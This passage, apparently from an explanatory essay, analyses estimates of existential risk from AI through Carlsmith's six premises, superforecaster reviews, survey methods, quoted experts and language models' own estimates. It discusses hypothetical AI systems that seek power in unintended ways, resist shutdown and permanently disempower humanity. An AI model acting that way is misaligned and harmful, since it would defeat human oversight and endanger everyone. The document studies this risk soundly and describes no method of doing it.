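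Many researchers share some of these doubts. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% were confident that present methods would be enough. But only 3.9% said that AGI was impossible, and someone may find a better method. A person who gives present methods a 20% chance of success, and a breakthrough a 50% chance of arriving in time if they fail, should put the chance of AGI at 60% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5).

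Ord gives a different reason to expect delay. Some skills, he argues, come from living through events, and running more copies of a system cannot give it experience of events that have not happened yet. He compares a superintelligence trained in a data centre to a brilliant new graduate, who might be the best applicant for any entry-level job but could not yet run Apple. He guesses that such a system could take anywhere from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job.

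This is a good argument against expecting the economy to change overnight. It is a weaker argument against catastrophe, because an AI system might not need senior-level skill in every profession to become dangerous. It would still need experience persuading people and handling opponents who respond to its moves, and it might have trouble getting that experience without revealing what it was doing.

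People on both sides of the dispute can expect better scores on short text tasks, so those scores will not settle it. An early arrival would become more likely if models passed eight hours on METR's measure well before 2028, handled month-long projects with unclear goals, or came up with research ideas that specialists adopted, or if the time between major advances shrank while spending and staff stayed about the same. A late arrival would become more likely if progress on METR's measure levelled off for a year or two despite heavy investment, or if models kept improving on tests while making the same elementary mistakes in unfamiliar work. Ord said in July that he still expected at least one blatant error per hour of conversation with the best models.

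Outsiders may not see this evidence in time. Of the 25 researchers Field interviewed, 17 expected AI companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Ord told Wiblin he could not entirely rule out that transformative AI had already been developed in secret, though he thought it unlikely.

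## Combining the steps into one probability

Toby Ord's one in ten for AI multiplies two guesses, and most of the argument about AI risk lies in the second, the chance of catastrophe once far more capable systems exist. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided that argument into six premises. He gave each a probability and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. A year later he said his estimate had risen above 10%. In 2023, a group of superforecasters who worked through the same premises put the chance at 1%.

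### Carlsmith's six premises

The estimate concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. An advanced system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. A planning system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. A strategically aware system has a model good enough for it to predict what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, makes plans but is not strategically aware, because its model covers only the board.

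This is a lower bar than the one for a powerful future system, which must outperform humans at nearly all such tasks. Carlsmith set it low on purpose, and warns that some APS systems might not be very threatening. Each of his premises assumes that the ones before it are true, and all of them concern the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
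3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

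0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

Carlsmith was least sure how to think about the third premise. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, but a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets. The premise also requires that developers want to use an unsafe system despite test results, regulation and the threat of lawsuits. For these reasons, he lowered his estimate to 40%.

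The fifth premise requires far more harm than the trillion dollars of damage in the fourth. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and a sixteenth of what the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid-19 cost the United States. Humanity has recovered from much worse. Carlsmith still gave the fifth premise 40%, because a world where AI had done a trillion dollars of damage would already have failed to act on earlier warnings.

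The 5% covers only misaligned systems that seek power, not misuse or other ways AI could cause a catastrophe. It also leaves out power-seeking that does not fit all six premises, for example by a system that someone builds out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

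He announced the rise to over 10% in a May 2022 note but left the six original figures unchanged. Certainty about the first premise would have raised the total to only 7.9%, and certainty about the first two to only 9.9%. He must therefore have become more worried about at least one of the later premises, or about catastrophes that the six premises don't cover.

### Where the superforecasters disagree

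Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, to have them review Carlsmith's report. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* records that 21 took part. They first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, where some other superforecasters joined in. They made their final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) gives the medians. The last two columns show the product of each person's or group's figures up to and including that row.

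| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Carlsmith, product so far | Superforecasters, product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
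| 6. An existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They thought it twice as likely that people would have strong incentives to build such systems and would find safe ones much harder to build than unsafe ones. After four premises, the two combined probabilities are still close, at roughly a one in ten chance that misaligned AI would cause a trillion-dollar disaster by 2070.

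The largest gap is at the fifth premise, where Carlsmith's figure is eight times higher. The superforecasters expected humanity to recover from 19 out of 20 such disasters. One defense of this estimate is that a trillion dollars of damage would leave nearly everyone alive, alarmed and in control of armies, laws and power stations, and rival companies and governments would have strong reasons to stop the systems responsible. But the premise also assumes that the first four have come true, so someone who imagines the disaster striking a competent and well-prepared world will give too low a figure. We can't tell from the medians whether the superforecasters made this mistake.

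The sixth premise, which concerns how bad it would be for humanity to lose control permanently, accounts for another factor of 2.4. Carlsmith considers this largely an ethical question, so he sees less reason to defer to good forecasters on it. If we substitute his 95%, the superforecasters' product rises to about 0.5%, still a tenth of his.

When the superforecasters estimated the total directly, they gave 1%, about five times the product of their medians. The medians may come from different people, or people may give lower answers when they go step by step. Comparing each forecaster's product with their direct estimate would help separate the two explanations.

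They also gave different answers to related questions. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, half their figure for APS systems, and the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2200 from out-of-control AGI at 6% if AGI arrives by 2070. Together these imply a risk of about 2.4% from early AGI alone. The longer deadline can explain why this is higher than 1%. Carlsmith notes that the definitions of AGI and APS systems differ, but questions whether they differ enough to justify the gap between 40% and 80%.

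Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, he was unsure how far to trust their record on such distant questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He did become somewhat more sceptical of his own view. He points out that higher figures from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, so lower ones should make him less confident.

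### How much of the total comes from the most capable systems

Carlsmith's product concerns a single class of systems. To compare classes, we can divide the future into cases by the most capable AI that people build during the century, multiply the probability of each case by the risk in that case, and add the results. The figures below are invented.

| Most capable AI built | Chance | Risk in that case | Contribution | Share of total |
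|---|---|---|---|---|
| About today's level | 10% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Human-level | 30% | 1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Far more capable than humans | 60% | 15% | 9% | 97% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **9.3%** | **100%** |

The last case accounts for 97% of the risk, although it has only a 60% chance of happening. In the next table, we lower that chance to see when the case stops accounting for most of the risk. We move the probability we remove to the other two cases, keeping their probabilities in the ratio of one to three.

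| Chance of far more capable AI | Total risk | Share from far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9.3% | 97% |
| 30% | 5.0% | 90% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 69% |
| 4.8% | 1.4% | 50% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 29% |

The other cases make up most of a person's estimated risk only if that person thinks far more capable AI is less than 5% likely. So someone can doubt that superintelligence will arrive this century and still assign most of the danger to it.

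The result depends on the assumption that far more capable AI is 15 times as dangerous as human-level AI. If we keep the chance of far more capable AI at 60% but lower the risk it poses from 15% to 0.5%, it accounts for only half of the total risk. Someone who thinks greater capability makes AI easier to control, or that institutions will tightly restrict all AI systems, could reasonably choose such a figure. The dispute over whether intelligence brings power therefore affects this share more than the dispute over when such AI will arrive.

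The share can also be large when the total is tiny. If we divide all three risks by 100, the total falls to 0.093% and the share stays at 97%. So two people can agree about which systems the risk would come from, even if one finds AI risk negligible and the other is very worried about it.

The table assigns risk to futures, and a future with far more capable AI would probably pass through a period of human-level AI first. If one percentage point of the 15% belongs to this earlier period, 0.6 points of the total move to human-level systems, and the share from far more capable systems drops from 97% to 90%. The correction would be larger if the earlier period were long or chaotic.

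### Whether a chain of steps makes the answer too low

In his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares praised Carlsmith's report as clear and well reasoned, and agreed that the risk was at least 5%. But he called that number "much too low" and put his own above 77%. Much of the difference comes from his expecting civilisation to respond incompetently, but he also objected to the method. Critics of this method use the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for splitting a claim into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them into a small one.

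Being too modest about each step can make the combined probability too low. If people won't go above 90% on any step, their total cannot exceed about 53% for six steps or 28% for twelve, however strong the evidence is.

A subtler mistake is to judge each step as if the earlier ones had taught us nothing. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. In the hard case, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and in the easy case each has a 10% chance. Taken separately, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 12.5%. The correct answer is the average of the two cases:

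(0.9<sup>3</sup> + 0.1<sup>3</sup>) ÷ 2 = 36.5%

The second and third figures were too low. If the first step has happened, alignment is probably hard, so the second figure should be 82% and the third 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives the correct 36.5%. The method therefore works if people can imagine the world in which the earlier steps have come true, but that is hard to do for the fifth of six premises about the year 2070.

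*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, by the forecaster Eli Lifland, criticises Carlsmith for asking only which things must go wrong for humanity to be disempowered. Lifland would also ask which things must go right to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The choice of question can greatly change the estimate. The risk is 33% if catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with an 80% chance of doing so, but 67% if safety requires five things to go right with the same chance each.

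Lifland's main example is the number of people who could build dangerous systems. Humanity is safe only if nobody ever deploys a system that takes over, but the premises can lead readers to consider only one system. With invented numbers, if each of 50 developers has an independent 2% chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or 64%. In practice the developers would copy one another's methods and learn from one another's accidents, so the chances would not be independent.

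Carlsmith replied that it was important to ask whether the world would reach a state where no one deploys such systems, and that his report could have stressed this more. But he thought that estimating the chance of a good future was too broad, since it would bring in misuse, other existential risks and futures that were merely mediocre. Lifland accepted that some of this was outside the project's scope, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe.

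Lifland's own figures suggest that the six premises do not force anyone to a low answer:

0.65 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 30%

Lifland's first and last figures match Carlsmith's, and his others are at most twice as high, yet his total is almost six times larger. Several modest disagreements in the same direction are enough to turn a 5% estimate into a 30% one. He predicted a 35% to 40% chance of existential catastrophes involving AI of any kind.

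Carlsmith tested his answer by using three premises instead of six. He gave a 65% chance that APS systems become possible, 35% that safe ones are then much harder to build, and 20% that unsafe ones then cause an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. He also rewrote the premises as reasons why humanity would be fine, and got about a 95% chance that it would be. He admits that neither is much of a test, because he had grown used to the six premises and was trying to keep his answers consistent.

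In a comment on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith warned of the opposite danger, that someone who doesn't break a claim into parts may overlook how many things it requires. A person who feels that the risk of AI takeover is 20% may never have asked whether anyone would build such systems, whether they would be unsafe and whether people could stop them. If this person accepts Carlsmith's 65% and 80% for the first two premises, they must give the remaining premises together a 38% chance to reach 20% (0.20 ÷ 0.52). They then have a specific number to examine, which they may stand by or find far too high.

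It therefore makes sense to estimate the total both ways and investigate any large difference. The direct estimate is not automatically more accurate when the two disagree. It can include routes the chain omits, while the chain makes it harder to forget a necessary step.

Estimates that start from safeguards have a related problem. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and disaster, each with holes, as in "Swiss cheese" models of accident prevention. Grossi argues that because of how the layers are related, someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another should put the risk higher than it first appears.

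The estimate can depend heavily on what "no reason to favour" means. Suppose there are four layers, and each matters only if the ones before it have failed. Someone with no reason to favour success or failure at each layer would give it an even chance of failing, which makes the risk 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6%. But there are also five possible endings, since any of the four layers might save humanity or all of them might fail. Someone with no reason to favour any ending would give each an equal chance, which makes the risk 20%, about three times as high.

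### When the inputs are uncertain

So far, each step has had a single probability. People are unsure what figure to give, though, and their uncertainty can span a very wide range. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a Future Fund essay contest, Bates calculated a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI, but he cared more about the spread around that number. He concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude.

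Suppose again that there are three steps, but that each now has either a 10% or a 90% chance of happening, with equal probability and independently of the others. There are then four kinds of world, depending on how many of the steps have the 90% chance.

| Steps with a 90% chance | Probability of such a world | Risk of catastrophe there |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
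| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

Bates is right that the average risk of 12.5% does not describe a typical world. The risk is below 1% in half of the worlds and below 12.5% in seven out of eight. Because the figures are multiplied, a single low one makes the product small, so the risk is high only in worlds where every figure is high.

If we repeatedly drew a world at random from this table, catastrophe would follow 12.5% of the time, and nearly three-quarters of the catastrophes would come from the one kind of world in which all three steps are likely. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention therefore needs the 12.5% rather than the typical figure. The spread might be more useful for choosing which measures to take, since measures that make sense in a world with a 73% risk could be wasteful in one with a 0.1% risk. Bates therefore urged funders to put much more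 effort into finding out which kind of world we are in.

Readers of the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, also debated which average to use. One option, the geometric mean of the odds, converts each probability into odds, multiplies the odds, takes the appropriate root and converts the result back to a probability. For the worlds above, this gives 3.2%, about a quarter of the ordinary average. One commenter considered it a good default for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, though he noted exceptions and said that Ord and others had argued against it. Another asked what could justify using it across possible worlds.

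The answer to the second commenter's question depends on whether a list of expert estimates is more like a set of opinions about one world or a set of possible worlds. When several experts study the same evidence, a very low forecast may reflect knowledge that the others lack, so there is a case for letting it pull the combined estimate down sharply. But if one person is unsure which of several worlds is real, the rules of probability require the ordinary average. Choosing between these views is a matter of judgement, and here the choice changes the combined estimate by a factor of four.

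All these calculations also assume that the list of steps is correct. Suppose someone accepts Bates's 1.6% if his model is sound, but sees a 20% chance that it is missing something important, in which case they would put the risk at 20%:

0.8 × 1.6% + 0.2 × 20% ≈ 5.3%

Most of the total now comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. The model could also overstate the risk. If it has left out an effective safeguard, the risk might be close to zero, but correcting for that could lower a 1.6% estimate by at most 1.6 points, while an error in the other direction could raise it by much more. Doubts about a model therefore tend to raise very low estimates and lower very high ones.

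### An outsider's attempt

Carlsmith acknowledged in 2021 that the people he most often discussed AI risk with were "heavily selected" for worrying about it, and that this probably influenced his thinking in ways he could not fully correct. By contrast, the mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (16 October 2026) that until recently he worried about climate change instead. He avoided thinking about extinction from AI partly because he was afraid of the moral responsibilities he might discover.

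Gowers changed course after Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal this summer, announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Tsimerman then set up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and invited Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers accepted because the stakes were high and he did not know how worried to be. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. Because this figure is an average over possible outcomes, it holds even if most of them are safe.

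Gowers sorts the debate into layers: the objections that first come to mind, the usual replies, the answers to those replies, and so on. He says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position, and asks only that people who dismiss the danger because of a first-layer objection find out how others have answered it. This guards against a mistake that Carlsmith's multiplication cannot catch, since someone can multiply six probabilities correctly even if one of them rests on an objection that specialists dealt with years ago. But people who know the answers must still judge how much weight they deserve, and specialists can share a blind spot.

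His own first-layer objection was that an AI system would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He put this to Eliezer Yudkowsky in a three-hour conversation in January 2025 that was never published. Carlsmith's definition of planning accounts for this objection, because it requires only that we can predict a system's behaviour by treating it as if it chose actions to reach objectives, whether or not it really has wants. A chess program, for example, can beat its opponent without wanting to win. Someone who still doubts that people will have much use for systems that behave this way across the whole of life might halve the probability of Carlsmith's second premise from 80% to 40%, which would reduce his original total from 5.1% to 2.6%.

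## Asking AI researchers for their estimates

The AI Impacts surveys that produced the HLMI dates also ask AI researchers to estimate the total risk directly, which avoids multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. In the latest survey, from December 2024, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, up from 5% in 2023. The mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

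These surveys cover only AI. We can learn from them how large researchers think the risk from AI is, but not what share of all existential risk it makes up.

### How the surveys work

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses for the 2024 survey and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. After AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

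Each respondent gets a random subset of the questions. This lets AI Impacts include more questions and word the same question differently for different people. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year by which HLMI would have a given chance of existing, and others for its chance of existing by a given year. The second group's answers implied that HLMI would take twice as long to arrive.

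The random assignment has also misled some readers, who saw that only about a quarter of respondents had answered a particular extinction question and assumed the rest had skipped it. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, explains that the others got a different version. About 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions.

### Three versions of the question

All three versions ask about the same outcome, extinction or similar disempowerment. These are the 2023 results.

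| What would cause it | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The median in the last row is twice the median in the first, though it should be no higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could end or disempower humanity. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the answers were equally spread out in both groups, chance would produce a gap of 3.2 points between the means in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. Psychologists have often found that people rate a specific story as more likely than a vaguer event that includes it.

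The time limit made much less difference. The median stayed the same, and the fall in the mean is small enough to be due to chance. Researchers may expect nearly all of the risk to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

No version asks about extinction alone, so the results do not show how much of the risk researchers assigned to it.

AI Impacts also asked all respondents about the long-run effects of advanced AI, including the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. The median was again 5%. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

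Estimates are much higher when much smaller losses count as catastrophic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of the 24 had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and according to Carlsmith, Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. This 10% is therefore not comparable to the AI Impacts 10%, which refers to the end of humanity.

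### Averages and round numbers

The mean is well above the median because nobody can answer below 0%, while a worried minority answers 50% or more. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers to the general question in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. Ten imaginary researchers could produce almost exactly the published result with these answers:

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 70%

The median estimate is 5% and the mean is 16.4%. The two highest estimates account for nearly three-quarters of the mean. If the highest estimate rose from 70% to 100%, the mean would rise to 19.4% and the median would not change. The median is therefore the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, while the mean also reflects how worried the most worried researchers are. The geometric mean of the odds, which some forecasters prefer, is not useful here because a single answer of 0% makes it zero.

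The median has its own weakness, which is that it tends to move in jumps. People tend to answer in round numbers, such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, so the median usually falls on one of them. If 51 people out of 100 answer 5% and 49 answer 10%, the median is 5%. If two people then switch from 5% to 10%, the median doubles, but the mean rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

The doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024 probably came from a small shift in answers. When AI Impacts pooled the three versions of the question in the later survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. With 1,489 answers, chance could easily have moved that share by two points, enough to put the pooled median below 10%. The mean for the general question rose by 2.1 points, or about an eighth. If half the respondents again saw that version, and their answers were as spread out as in 2023, chance would produce a change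 this large about one time in twenty. Researchers probably did become somewhat more worried, but by much less than the doubling of the median suggests.

Another doubt is whether people who say 5% mean it. Someone who rarely works with probabilities might write 5% for "very unlikely" when 0.01% would be closer to what they think. AI Impacts lists this among the common criticisms. It could well apply to the small answers, and so to a median of 5%, but it doesn't explain well why 26% of respondents in 2024 gave a chance of 25% or more.

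### The people who did not reply

About nine in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 did not reply. If people who worry about AI are more likely to fill in a survey about it, the risk estimates will be too high. The response rate has also fallen. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted for the first survey responded, or 21%. The rate in 2023 was 15%.

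AI Impacts replies that such rates are normal for a survey of this size, which is true but does not make them harmless. Its better answers concern how it recruits people and what they do once they have started:

- The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.
- AI Impacts paid respondents about $50 each, which gives people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part.
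- About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. Even if all the people who left early had been the least worried, the median would still have been 5%.
- Respondents who had thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines only "a little" or "very little" also had a median of 5%.

The last point is good evidence that campaigners do not account for the result. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, so there were few campaigners among them. But the evidence is weaker than it looks because respondents gave round numbers. Two groups can both have a median of 5% even if 30% of one and 49% of the other gave 10% or more. Comparing those shares, or the means, would reveal differences that the medians hide.

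It also doesn't cover people who found the subject silly and closed the page. Around 15% of those who looked at the questions in 2023 answered none, though AI Impacts notes that they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up a tenth of those who did not respond, but she doubts the share is that large.

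Some groups were less likely to take part in the surveys, which could have raised or lowered the overall risk estimates. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average researcher to take part in 2023, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to take part, but they gave higher estimates of the risk. In 2024, researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. Some of their staff are among the most worried people in the field, but others presumably work there because they are less worried.

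Even a modest non-response bias would bring the median below 10%. Suppose that 51% of the people who replied would give at least 10%, but only 40% of those who did not reply would. Then only about 41% of everyone invited would give at least 10%, so the median would be below 10%. A much safer conclusion is that about 760 published AI researchers put the chance at 10% or more, which is true however the others would have answered. For similar reasons, Grace makes only limited claims for the survey. She doesn't think the forecasts are highly reliable, but she thinks they disprove the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

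Some critics object to asking the question at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that framing questions around extinction promotes a particular view of AI, which it links to the effective altruism movement. AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents in 2023 first saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality. It also says it has little reason to please its funders because it can easily find funding.

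The critics are right that a direct question can make a worry seem more prominent than it is. Portfolio cites another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in free-form answers. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still spend more time worrying about fake videos. But the finding that half of AI researchers give at least 10% is a poor guide to what they worry about most.

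### Asking other people

The choice of group can matter more than any detail of wording. The table compares several groups that answered similar questions.

| Who answered | When | Answers | Median | Mean | Difference from the general AI Impacts question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | – |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Not stated | 10% | 18.3% | None |
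| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | 59 | 25% | 34% | Any cause, before 2100 |
| Audience before a Harvard talk | March 2026 | 89 | 40–60% | 50.5% | AI companies proceed largely unimpeded |
| The same audience afterwards | March 2026 | 89 | 60–80% | 56.9% | AI companies proceed largely unimpeded |

The 59 leaders were attending the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on these risks, and had agreed to share their answers. None of them gave less than 5%, and nine gave 70% or more. Their worry is unsurprising, since people who think the danger is negligible rarely make a career of preventing it. They have also thought about the arguments for longer than most AI researchers, so their views deserve some weight, but the survey can't show how much their estimates reflect that knowledge rather than the concerns that drew them to the field.

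The question they answered did not name AI as the cause, so the 25% also includes the risk from pandemics, nuclear war and all other causes. The respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it.

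Researchers who expected AGI sooner tended to see a higher risk, but the link was weak. The correlation was −0.25, so differences in expected dates accounted for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Most of the disagreement must be about something else, such as how hard AI is to control or what counts as disempowerment.

The Harvard audience had come to hear Nate Soares present *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin, who had collected them from colleagues. Soares and Kestin report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The median estimate of the risk rose by one answer band, from about 50% to about 70%, but the mean rose by only six percentage points, so here too the median exaggerates the change.

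People who knew little about the subject changed their answers most. Of these 15 people, nine gave a higher answer after the event and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their answers and none raised them. These groups are very small, and some of the audience may have felt pressure to give a higher answer. Still, newcomers' estimates rose by an average of 12 points after an hour's discussion, which suggests that they were not firmly held. The same may be true of estimates from the many AI researchers who told AI Impacts that they had hardly thought about the matter.

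### Figures from named individuals

Newspapers more often quote individuals, whose estimates tend to be higher than the median in the surveys of researchers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two examples. Geoffrey Irving, who formerly worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of human extinction at about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

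Williams's 70% estimate assumes that there is no effective regulation or slowdown. If he thought there was a 50% chance of one or the other, and that either would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40% (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10%).

Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Calling 10% reasonable is weaker than forecasting it, because a person could also find 3% or 30% reasonable. He spoke the same week that Evan Hubinger's figure of over 10% for the same period made the news, so the two should not count as separate confirmations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is more pessimistic than either, declines to give a percentage.

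Quoted figures are not a representative sample of researchers' estimates, because someone who resigns in protest or predicts a 70% chance of extinction makes headlines, while someone who would say 0.5% is seldom asked. People might also give lower figures in public than they would anonymously, which would bias quoted figures downward. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* considered whether anonymity explained the high answers in one survey. It could not be the whole explanation, because three earlier anonymous surveys, including the 2008 conference survey and one by AI Impacts, had produced notably lower answers to similar questions.

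Recent polls have asked researchers about plausibility or policy instead of probability. Playtech reports that in the October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. "Very plausible" doesn't correspond to a specific percentage, and a "major risk" need not be an existential one.

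*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This result measures support for a policy rather than estimated risk. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers preferred faster progress over the next five years and 34% preferred slower, although half of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether a slowdown would reduce it, or whether it would be worth the drawbacks.

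### Asking language models

In November 2026, Julian Kauk of the University of Jena asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question, word for word. He reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that their mean answer was 10.2%, and that the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%.

Kauk says that the models' answers are not independent judgements. The models share much of their training text, and in 18% of their explanations they referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. If 241 independent experts had agreed this closely, we could be confident of their average to within about 0.6 percentage points. But averaging removes only the errors that differ from one respondent to the next, so it would leave any errors the models share.

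The match with the latest AI Impacts median is partly a coincidence. Half of the models came out before 5 March 2026, six months before AI Impacts published its new median of 10%, and Kauk gave none of them access to the web. They could have learned the number from many older sources, including Ord's book.

The more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to about 13% for the most expensive. Better reasoning might explain the difference, which would be a little worrying, but the estimates barely changed when Kauk let the models reason for longer. This suggests that they were not working the number out from the arguments. The expensive models may have been trained on more text about AI risk, or their developers may have trained them to answer differently.

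Kauk suggests testing whether models still give such figures when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. Until someone runs this test, the 241 answers should add almost nothing to confidence in the 10% figure.

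## Asking forecasters to compare AI with other causes

Researchers cannot estimate AI's share of the total risk from the AI Impacts surveys. They have to ask the same people about AI and about other dangers, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with a tournament in 2022 and a panel of experts in 2026. The tournament's superforecasters thought extinction very unlikely but considered AI its most likely cause. In 2026, the median expert attributed two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

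### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought superforecasters together with specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. Participants first made their own forecasts, then exchanged arguments in teams and revised their answers. The organisers gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts. For dates after 2030, they therefore also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, and rewarded those who came closest. This method, called reciprocal scoring, gives people a reason to think carefully. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who do well at it are also good at short-range forecasting, but nobody knows whether they are also good at forecasting the end of the century.

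These are the superforecasters' medians for 2100. The last column divides the extinction figure by the figure for a global catastrophe.

| Cause | Global catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
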